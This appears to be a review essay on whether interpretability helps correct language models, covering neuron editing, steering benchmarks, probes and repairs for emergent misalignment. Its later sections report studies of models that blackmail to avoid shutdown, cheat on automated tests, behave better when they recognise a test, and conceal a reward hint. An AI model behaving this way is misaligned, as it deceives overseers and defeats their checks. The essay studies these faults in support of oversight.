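Small edits don't reach a fact's consequences, perhaps partly because the fact has no single location. Meng and colleagues had already tested an older method that picks out the neurons most responsible for a fact and changes only those. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 29% of cases, compared with 22% before.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted each neuron by what it adds to a model's output as well as by what activates it, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher could therefore still understand how the model recalled the fact, even though it was spread across many neurons.

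They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This fits the suggestion that an edit at one layer can override information from another, since adding the same thing to the running vector would have much the same meaning at either layer.

Knowing which neurons contribute to a fact doesn't make the fact easy to edit. An engineer would still have to change many of them, and some also contribute to other facts. In one version of Llama, a single neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. If she altered that neuron to correct a mistake about the program, she might also disturb the model's answers about the Bible, but she would at least know to check them.

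Editing is much simpler when engineers have designed the storage. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, calculate the weights of a feed-forward network directly from a list of facts, without training. A transformer block can then use the network to recall the facts, and the researchers can edit the facts without retraining. This result supports the theory behind ROME by showing that a feed-forward network can serve as an efficient memory. But Garcia and colleagues know exactly how their network stores each fact because they designed it, whereas an engineer editing a trained model has to work out a storage scheme that nobody designed.

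## Do features that reveal a behaviour also change it?

Engineers can correct a model without changing its weights by steering it, which means altering its activations while it runs. To do this, they need a direction in which to push the activations. Directions that reveal a behaviour, such as one that a probe uses to detect it or a feature that becomes active whenever it occurs, often have little effect on what the model does, even though they are an obvious choice. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, call this the "predict/control discrepancy", a term they take from Wattenberg and Viégas.

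### Why a good predictor can be a poor lever

Suppose a model reads messages from patients and has to say which ones are urgent. Two of its activations, a and b, carry information about the right answer y, which is +1 for an urgent message and −1 for a harmless one:

a = y + e₁ and b = y + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are random noise drawn from bell curves with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The model answers "urgent" if b is above zero, and nothing later in the model uses a, so it gets about 84% of messages right. Someone who classified the messages by a instead would get about 98% right.

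A probe trained on both activations will depend mostly on a, because a is less noisy. The best linear probe computes 4a + b and predicts "urgent" if the result is above zero. It is right about 99% of the time. For example, an urgent message might have an a of 1.2 and a b of −0.3.

| What the engineer does | a | b | Probe (4a + b) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | −0.3 | 4.5, urgent | Harmless |
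| Adds 3 to a | 4.2 | −0.3 | 16.5, urgent | Harmless |
| Adds 0.5 to b | 1.2 | 0.2 | 5.0, urgent | Urgent |

Adding 3 to a greatly raises the probe's score but doesn't change the model's answer. A much smaller change to b does.

Engineers could predict this if they knew how sensitive the output is to each activation. A small step of length α along a direction v changes the output by about α(g · v), where g is the list of sensitivities. In this example g is (0, 1). The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.97, 0.24), so each step changes b by only about a quarter of the step's length. Subtracting the average activations for harmless messages from those for urgent ones gives the direction (0.71, 0.71), which predicts slightly worse than the probe but changes b almost three times as much for a step of the same length.

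A large enough push along the probe's direction would still change the answer, but it would also move *a* far outside its usual range. That does no harm here because nothing uses *a*. In a real model, other computations might use it, so the push could make the model's text incoherent.

Raising b also makes the model more likely to answer "urgent" to any message, including harmless ones, so an engineer has to count the new false alarms as well as the misses she has fixed.

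A probe's accuracy is a correlation, like the one between insight and outcome in therapy. An engineer can test whether an activation affects the model's behaviour by changing it, but a therapist cannot change a patient's insight without changing anything else.

### A test on medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in medical triage, where mistakes matter. They collected 400 patient messages, which three doctors sorted into 256 harmless ones and 144 containing a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Two small language models then acted as triage assistants, and a program searched their replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day" to determine whether they had detected a hazard.

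Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 harmless messages. Yet a probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982. The AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hazardous message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Basu and colleagues concluded that the model encoded nearly complete information about the hazards but failed to use it.

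They tried to correct the missed hazards with four methods. The first used the other model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. Researchers can set any of these concepts to a level between 0 and 1. For each type of hazard, the team picked the 20 concepts that differed most between detected and missed cases, and tried setting them to five different levels. As a control, they did the same with random concepts.

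The remaining three methods steered Qwen. For the first, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at a middle layer and found 3,695 features significantly associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average level in detected cases, or to twice that level. For the other two, they subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected hazards, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations at layer 22 or layer 23.

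| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned off (best level) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Detected-minus-missed vector, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Detected-minus-missed vector, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method would raise the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 out of 144. This is a real gain for a triage service, but the method would still miss 60 of the hazards that were originally missed. Turning off hazard concepts did no better than turning off random ones, and the sparse-autoencoder features changed no verdicts.

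### How much did the model know about the hazards?

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. They subtracted the share of hazards the model detected (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%), but these are different measures, so the difference has no clear meaning. On accuracy, which applies to both, the probe scored 96% and the model 70%. That gap is still large, so the choice of measure isn't the study's main problem.

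A more serious problem is where the messages came from.

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a doctor for the study | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages from patients' records | 12 | 188 |

Most hazards came from the invented messages and most harmless cases from the real ones. A doctor's invented example probably differs from a real message in length, spelling and completeness, and a probe can learn such differences without learning anything about medicine. A classifier that only recognized the source would have an AUROC of

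0.5 + (132/144 − 68/256)/2 ≈ 0.83

It would also classify 320 of the 400 messages (80%) correctly, more than the model did. Basu and colleagues do not discuss this.

The probe must have used something besides the source. It made only 15 mistakes, so even if all of them were on the doctor's 200 messages, it classified at least 92.5% of those correctly. Always guessing "hazard" would have been right for only 66% of them.

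The probes' accuracy could still come from vocabulary alone. The researchers averaged the activations over all the words in a message, and a probe on the first layer already had an AUROC of 0.96. The model has done little processing at that point, so the average mostly reflects which words the message contains. If "overdose" and "pregnant" occur mainly in hazardous messages, a probe can succeed by detecting those words, even if the model doesn't represent the danger to the patient. The researchers could have tested this by comparing the probe with a simple classifier trained on word counts, but they report no such comparison.

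In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar problem in training probes to detect harmful requests. Their harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets, which also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They removed these differences before comparing their probes.

The model's own score is also uncertain. The program that checked its replies searched for phrases addressed to the patient, such as "call your doctor", and missed advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the number of detected hazards rose from 65 to 105 out of 144. Basu and colleagues report this and argue that it doesn't bias the steering results, because they used the same program before and after steering.

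This defence is not convincing. If the better program is right, about half of the 79 "missed" hazards were correct answers in different words, so no method could have fixed them. Some of the 19 "fixed" answers may also have changed only in wording, for example from "contact the provider" to "contact your provider". The researchers would have to run the better program on the steered replies too to find out how much steering helped.

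### Did the steering methods get a fair chance?

Steerling-8B could barely do the task. It flagged 35% of the hazardous messages and 30% of the harmless ones. Among the doctor's messages, it flagged 36% of the hazards. If it had answered those hazardous messages again at random, with a 36% chance of flagging each one, it would have fixed about 30 of its 85 misses and lost about 30 of its 47 correct detections. That is close to what happened when the researchers turned off random concepts. Concept steering may have done little more than make a nearly random model answer again.

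There was also little activity to turn off, since more than 99.9% of the concept activations were below 0.01. The selected hazard concepts were almost equally active in detected and missed cases. This is a useful finding about Steerling-8B, because its designers intended people to inspect and override these concepts, but it is much weaker evidence about models in which the relevant features are active.

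The researchers trained the sparse autoencoder on far too little data. They used 62,662 activations, fewer than four for each of the 16,384 features in its dictionary. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on 200 million tokens each, about 3,200 times as many. The dictionary also wasn't very sparse. An average of 1,455 features were active for each token, so each one probably contributed little.

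Basu and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on more text might isolate hazard features better. They trained their own because they found no ready-made one for this model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), published two months later, describes sparse autoencoders for Qwen models and how to steer with them, so a better test may now be easier to run.

Setting 20 features at layer 14, even to twice their usual level, changed none of the model's verdicts. This is strange, because adding a short random vector at layer 23 changed 14 of them. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The change may instead have been too small, or a programming error may have kept it from reaching the model. The researchers report no test that would distinguish these explanations.

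The vector that worked best may do worse on new patients, because the researchers tested it on the same messages they had used to calculate it. They also didn't report how steering affected the 256 harmless messages. In the example with a and b, raising b would fix many misses by making the model answer "urgent" more often, which would look like a success if only the hazardous messages were counted.

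However, the vector may be able to correct more errors than the study shows. At strength 1 it fixed five misses and lost five correct detections, no better than a random vector. At strength 5 it gained ten cases overall, while a random vector lost six. At strength 10, the highest tested, it gained 15, so the benefit was still growing, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at that strength.

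They also never steered along the direction that separates hazardous from harmless messages. Instead, they used the difference between detected and missed hazards, which overlapped only moderately with that direction (a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical). This was sensible because it targets the difference between right and wrong answers, but it means the study didn't directly test whether the probe's direction controls the model's output.

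Basu and colleagues found that four quick attempts to correct two small models mostly failed, which does not establish the "fundamental limitations" in steering that they see in their results. Rules such as the European Union's AI Act expect people to oversee high-risk systems, and the researchers are still right that regulators should ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps to detect and correct errors before relying on it.

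### Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

An engineer who wants a model to behave differently can also just tell it to. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering with this kind of prompting and other simple methods. Each test pairs an ordinary instruction, such as "write a poem", with a concept the model should work into its answer, such as baseball. For the prompting baseline, another language model writes a prompt telling the model to include the concept.

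An AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score combines them as a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, so a model that repeats "baseball" fifty times gets no credit. This matters for steering because a stronger push usually adds more of the concept but makes the text worse.

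The researchers tested two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights.

| Method | What it involves | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A light form of fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | A direction trained on examples of the concept | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature whose label matches the concept | 0.165 |
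| Probe | The direction that best detects the concept | 0.098 |

The probe shows the gap between prediction and control most clearly. It was among the best methods for detecting a concept, with an AUROC of 0.940, but had the lowest steering score in the table. Wu and colleagues conclude that "better classification does not directly lead to better steering".

Bhalla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different tests. They tried to make four models mention one of ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess or San Francisco, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. Steering often worked, but its success varied between topics and models. It tended to make the text less coherent and did worse overall than prompting.

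The logit lens steered best in those tests. It translates activations directly into the model's output vocabulary, so each direction corresponds to a word the model could produce next. Sparse autoencoders and probes instead identify directions by what activates them. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that probes pick up accidental correlations and that the labels on sparse-autoencoder features are often wrong. Their result also fits the example with a and b, because a direction defined by its effect on the output must affect the output. However, the advantage may be limited to topics that a single word can express, and no single word expresses deceiving a user.

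Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow prompts. The objection matters if the aim is to find out whether features capture real concepts, but it matters less to an engineer who just wants to change a model's behaviour, since she can write a prompt in a minute.

A better objection is that these benchmarks measure how well a method adds a topic, while most repairs are meant to do something else. An engineer may want to remove a tendency that is missing from the model's descriptions of itself, or one that returns when a user writes a clever prompt. Prompting could work much less well in these cases. Steering may therefore still correct some faults despite its low scores in *AxBench*, but those scores show that an engineer should try prompting first.

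### Comparing sparse autoencoders with simple probes

Sparse autoencoders might still be the better tool for revealing a behaviour, even if they are poor at changing it. Smith and colleagues tested this on the practical problem of recognizing when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

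The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well at detecting jailbreaks. If the features are the concepts the model really uses, a detector built from a few of them should learn few accidental details of the training examples, and so should be better at detecting new jailbreaks.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations and doesn't require interpreting them, was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features fit them and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the sparse autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

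A further test suggests this may be because the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations lost some information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on the reconstruction instead of the activations themselves, and these probes also did worse on new jailbreaks. They leave open whether the model has a single concept of harmful intent that the autoencoder failed to learn, or whether the probe combines many smaller concepts.

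Because of this and similar work elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They cite other disappointing results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, who had also compared sparse autoencoders with simpler probes. The team still found the autoencoders helpful for exploring data. They used one to find the brackets and other accidental differences between their datasets, although they note that Kantamneni and colleagues had found simpler methods similarly effective for this purpose.

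In these results, the best detector explained the least. It was a linear probe, which gives a score without showing what the score is based on. For many purposes a score is enough. A developer can run a probe alongside the model and block a request or call in a human when the score is high, without changing anything inside the model. In the example with a and b, this would be the best solution, because the probe is right more often than any version of the model that reads only b. Basu and colleagues suggest the same approach for triage, with a probe that flags messages the model may have misjudged. But they would first have to test their probe on many more real messages, since only 12 of theirs contained a hazard.

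### Choosing features by what they do

Since *AxBench*, researchers have made sparse autoencoders considerably better at steering, mostly by choosing features more carefully. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and measured how interpretable each one was and how well it steered. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature and then predict from the description which texts would activate the feature.

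The more interpretable autoencoders worked only slightly better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair, the more interpretable autoencoder would also be better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest when only about 50 features were active per token and disappeared at 500 or more, which is another reason not to expect much from the autoencoder that Basu and colleagues trained.

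Wang and colleagues then chose features by their effect instead of their descriptions. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the model's confidence about the next token changed. Features that changed it a lot, in either direction, became candidates for steering. In the three models, average scores on the *AxBench* scale rose from 0.13 to 0.33, 0.17 to 0.40 and 0.14 to 0.29. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the researchers tried several groups of candidates for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best. Once they had chosen features this way, interpretability no longer predicted steering (the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero).

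A feature's interpretability score and its usefulness for steering unsurprisingly don't always match. The score measures how well someone can predict when the feature becomes active, which depends on the feature's inputs, while steering depends on what later parts of the model do with the feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen blame bad labels instead. To get better labels, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the others, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and steered with those. On several forums, the features scored close to what *AxBench* reports for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. The features still did worse than prompting.

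This is a large improvement, but not all of it comes from better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best steering strength for each feature, while *AxBench* used one strength for all features. Prompting also scored higher on their topics, so the topics were probably easier. And they started from the features that best matched a tag, whereas an engineer correcting a particular fault may find that the dictionary has no feature for it.

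Jørgensen and Hansen also found that features steered almost as well when selected for their close match to a human label, without testing their effect on the output. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability hardly predicts steering, because Wang and colleagues compared whole autoencoders by the average quality of their features, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best-labelled features within an autoencoder. An autoencoder with clearer features on average may steer no better than another, even though its clearest features steer well.

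Researchers disagree on how many features to steer with. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) recommends using only the most relevant one. Constant steering often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie weakened the steering with each new token. Steering with a reasoning feature then produced step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, and did better than steering with a vector calculated from the difference between two sets of examples. The two methods did equally well on a test of following instructions.

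*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) recommends the reverse, which is to add related features to the steering vector, weighted by their similarity to the ones already selected. Sparse autoencoders often split one concept into several narrower features, so a single feature may carry only part of what an engineer wants to change. Both recommendations may be right for different behaviours, since an autoencoder may represent one concept with a single feature and split another into ten.

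Engineers may not need a sparse autoencoder to steer a model. In November 2026, researchers reported that single neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods do. This fits Shone and Dunlap's approach of interpreting neurons partly by what they add to the output. Neurons are already part of the model, so engineers who use them don't have to train an autoencoder or lose the information that its reconstruction leaves out. But steering with a neuron that contributes to unrelated facts, like Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, could have side effects.

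### Predicting which features will steer

Testing every feature is the surest way to find the ones that change a behaviour effectively, but it makes little use of interpretability. An engineer can amplify thousands of features and keep the ones that work without understanding any of them. Understanding would contribute more if she could use it to choose which features to test.

In preliminary work from Anthropic's interpretability team, published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. Similar texts activated them, and both directly promoted words for green. The model answered "Red" when the researchers suppressed one of them, but still answered "Green" when they suppressed the other.

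The two features had different effects because they influenced different later features. The one that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other was connected to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, so the researchers predicted that it would matter for a question about those codes. When they asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

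This is the example with a and b in a real model, but here the feature that did nothing for the first question did have a use, which the researchers could identify from its connections. How well a feature works for changing a model's behaviour depends on the question as well as on the feature.

To see whether this works more generally, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular question when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. They scored the ranking as

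(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so that 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| What Opus could see about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts that activate it, plus its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard descriptions, Opus did little better than guessing. This suggests that choosing a feature by its label is risky, although the researchers deliberately made the groups hard by picking features that looked alike. Connections helped only modestly. With five candidates, a score of 0.355 puts the right feature between second and third place on average. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like a talk at a lab meeting.

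With only five features, an engineer would do better to suppress each one and see what happens than to predict its effect. Predictions become useful when there are too many features to test, as with the millions in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature can matter for one question and not for another, so nobody could test them all on every question. Even modestly accurate predictions could save a lot of work by letting engineers start with the features most likely to matter.

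Goel and colleagues also tried the method on blackmail. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several of its features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers amplified that feature, but not when they amplified any of the others.

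The feature identified from the connections can cause the behaviour. But the experiment created a fault in a model that didn't have it, while an engineer usually needs to remove a fault that already exists. She would need to know whether suppressing the same feature stops a model that already blackmails people from doing so, and whether that works better than telling the model not to or training it on better examples.

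## Where has understanding a model's mechanism led to a correction that worked?

Orgad and colleagues offer a checklist for judging whether an interpretability finding has helped with a problem like this. They say researchers should propose a concrete action, test it on large models and realistic data, show that it beats prompting and fine-tuning, and check that it leaves unrelated abilities intact. The comparison with simpler methods is the hardest part. Orgad and colleagues complain of "grading on a curve", because researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with one another. They concede that their success stories make up a small part of the literature, and that developers still align models by fine-tuning and choosing data.

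### A narrow fault that spreads

The best case to judge by this standard is emergent misalignment, because researchers have tried to repair it both with and without looking inside the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant adds security holes to its code without telling the user. Although the examples contained only code, the model then gave misaligned answers to eight ordinary questions about 20% of the time. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans, or that a bored user should take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o almost never did this.

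Betley and colleagues also trained a copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for security holes for a computer security class. This copy hardly misbehaved, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the problem. The problem seemed to come from the kind of assistant the examples implied, one that secretly harms its users. The researchers learned this from the model's answers, without examining any activations.

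In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They listed the features that had become more active and steered with them to see which ones affected misalignment. The most important was a feature they called the "toxic persona", which responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer.

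The OpenAI team's result is stronger evidence than Goel and colleagues' blackmail experiment, because the team used the feature to reduce a fault as well as to create one. Researchers can therefore find a feature behind a real fault and use it to reduce that fault, but this answers only part of the question.

But the team also reported a simpler repair. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, and after 120 examples it gave no misaligned answers on their test. Good examples from an unrelated subject could also reverse the fault. An engineer who had never heard of the toxic persona could have done this in an afternoon, without having to keep steering the model afterwards.

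The feature was more useful as a warning. In some models trained on mostly good data with a small share of bad examples, it became more active even though the team's tests still found no misalignment. A developer monitoring it could have inspected the training data before anything visibly went wrong.

### Intervening during training

Two other groups used a model's internals to prevent a fault instead of repairing it. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied traits that a developer might want to avoid, such as malice, flattery or making things up. They prompted each of two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to show a trait and then to avoid it. They then subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first.

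The further fine-tuning moved a model along the resulting vector, the more of the trait the model showed afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test.

Adding the vector during training worked better. Suppose matching the bad examples requires an activation of 3 along the malice direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model produces the 3 by itself. If the engineers add 3 during training, the activation already matches the examples, so training doesn't change the weights to produce it. When the engineers stop adding the vector, the activation falls back to 0. In practice the match is less exact, but this preventative steering limited the growth of unwanted traits and harmed the model's general knowledge less than steering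 afterwards did.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) did almost the reverse in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They removed the unwanted direction throughout training:

h' = h − (h · u)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h · u measures how much of it the activation h contains. If h is (2, 3) and u is (0, 1), the next layer receives (2, 0). The model can't use this direction during training, so strengthening it would not bring the answers closer to the examples. Training has to fit the examples another way. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction.

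This method depends on interpretation more than the others do. The researchers collected candidate directions from the model's activations, looked at the texts that activated each one, and marked those that seemed related to something unwanted. They didn't have to change the training data or collect examples of good answers to general questions. Models with 24 and 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers about a tenth as often and still learned the coding task.

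### Repairs that need no internals

A few months later, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) described a much easier way to prevent the fault. They put a sentence such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the bad training examples and left it out when they used the model. The prompt accounts for the bad behaviour, so training does less to make the model malicious in general. This extends Betley and colleagues' comparison, in which a harmless reason for the insecure code had the same effect.

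MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested the idea under more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat on the automatic tests that graded its code, and then became misaligned in other situations too. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its misalignment in other situations fell by 75% to 90%.

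| Repair | When engineers apply it | What they need | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the toxic-persona feature | While the model runs | A sparse autoencoder and many steering tests | Fewer misaligned answers |
| Preventative steering | During the bad training | Contrasting prompts and access to activations | Less growth in unwanted traits |
| Concept ablation | During the bad training | Directions that a person or a model has interpreted | About a tenth as many misaligned answers |
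| Training on secure code | After the bad training | 120 good examples | No misaligned answers on the test |
| Inoculation prompting | During the bad training | A sentence or two | 75% to 90% less misalignment in Anthropic's experiment |

These results come from different models and tests, so they don't show which repair is best. The papers on preventative steering and concept ablation came out before those on inoculation prompting, so they couldn't compare their methods with it. A fair test would train copies of one model on the same bad data, apply a different repair to each copy, and measure misalignment, general ability and cost.

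The three repairs that use internals do well on the checklist's test of concreteness but less well on realism, because the researchers created the faults on purpose. The most important test here is whether they beat simpler methods, and there is no good evidence that they do. Anthropic's experiment was the most realistic of these, and its repair was a change of wording.

Understanding did contribute to inoculation prompting, which works because it changes what the training examples imply about the assistant. Someone had to realize that this implication matters, but researchers could learn that from behaviour alone, by changing the requests and watching what the model did. This is general knowledge about a type of fault, like the theory of what maintains a phobia, and engineers can apply it without examining the particular model.

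Examining a model's internals might still have an advantage when nobody knows in advance what the model will learn from its training. An engineer can't write an inoculation prompt against a trait she hasn't thought of, and Chen and colleagues' method has the same limit because it starts from a named trait. With concept ablation, she could look through the candidate directions and find one she hadn't expected. It is uncertain whether people would recognize a harmful direction without already knowing about the harm, since Casademunt and colleagues knew what kind of misbehaviour they were trying to prevent.

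### Steering against the awareness of being tested

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the testing of a commercial model. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model was still not perfectly aligned, but it had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one.

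A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in a model's activations for its awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while repeating the tests. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The team changed the model's behavior with only a very incomplete understanding of how it recognized tests.

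This case meets more of the checklist than the repairs for emergent misalignment do. The team worked on a leading model, during a real audit, on a problem that had made the existing tests almost useless. A simpler method is to write test situations realistic enough that the model doesn't recognize them as artificial, but Nanda and colleagues expect this to become very difficult as models improve.

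But subtracting the vector made the measurement more accurate without correcting the model. Similarly, if a patient behaves calmly only when his therapist is watching, a hidden camera will show his temper more accurately but won't improve it. Anthropic learned that its model still had a problem, but solving it would have required something else, probably more training.

The 8% figure is also uncertain. The true rate may be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed the awareness. It may instead be lower, because steering can disturb a model in other ways, and some of the misbehaviour may have been a side effect. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work. Subtracting other vectors of the same length would show how much misbehaviour comes from disturbing the model in general.

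### Translating activations into English

Steering against a known direction requires an engineer to know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool for finding out. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the vector, giving ĥ. Training rewards both copies for making ĥ close to h, and the researchers score the result as

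1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstruction that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The tools that Anthropic trained on three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training does not reward the tool's paragraphs for being true or readable. They start out readable because the researchers first train the tool on summaries written by Claude, and they mostly stay readable. But they often contain false details. Given a text about Korean history, the tool may mention a chronicle that the text never names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several points in the text. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has a verified record of what a model was computing.

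They also showed that the explanations have some connection to what the model does. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a hint that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the tool's explanation at one point in the prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two made it give odd numbers much more often, while steering with a random vector had less effect.

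This correction was made inside the network and follows directly from an explanation, but it is a toy example. The researchers could not reliably reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service, and deleting the hint from the system prompt made the model give an odd number every time.

### Tracing a fault to its training data

The tool was more useful in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" probably didn't cause the switch, because the tool's explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations referred to the eventual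 language well before the model used it, and almost never to other foreign languages.

The model seemed to have learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply mistakenly left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The diagnosis is convincing because the researchers predicted the result before they found it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how often the model switched languages before and after anyone corrected the data, so the diagnosis is not yet evidence of a successful repair. The repair would also be ordinary, because engineers who know the examples are faulty can fix or delete them and retrain the model without editing its activations.

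The researchers might also have found the faulty examples without the tool. A simple program can detect the language of a text, and an engineer who saw the model answer English prompts in Russian might well have searched the training data for the same mismatch. The researchers did not test how long this would have taken. The search would have been much harder for a subtler fault, such as a model becoming evasive with users who seem to be lawyers.

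An explanation can also change what engineers think they need to fix. In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The interpretability tool's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer, rather than lying about the calculator's result. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the conflict without planning to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces the influence of features, supported the account of the calculation.

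An engineer who believed the model was lying might train it on examples about honesty. If the problem is that the model relies on its own arithmetic over its tools' results, training it on examples in which it reports conflicting results would work better. The diagnosis could therefore lead to a better correction, but the researchers don't report trying either kind of training.

### A direct test of diagnosis

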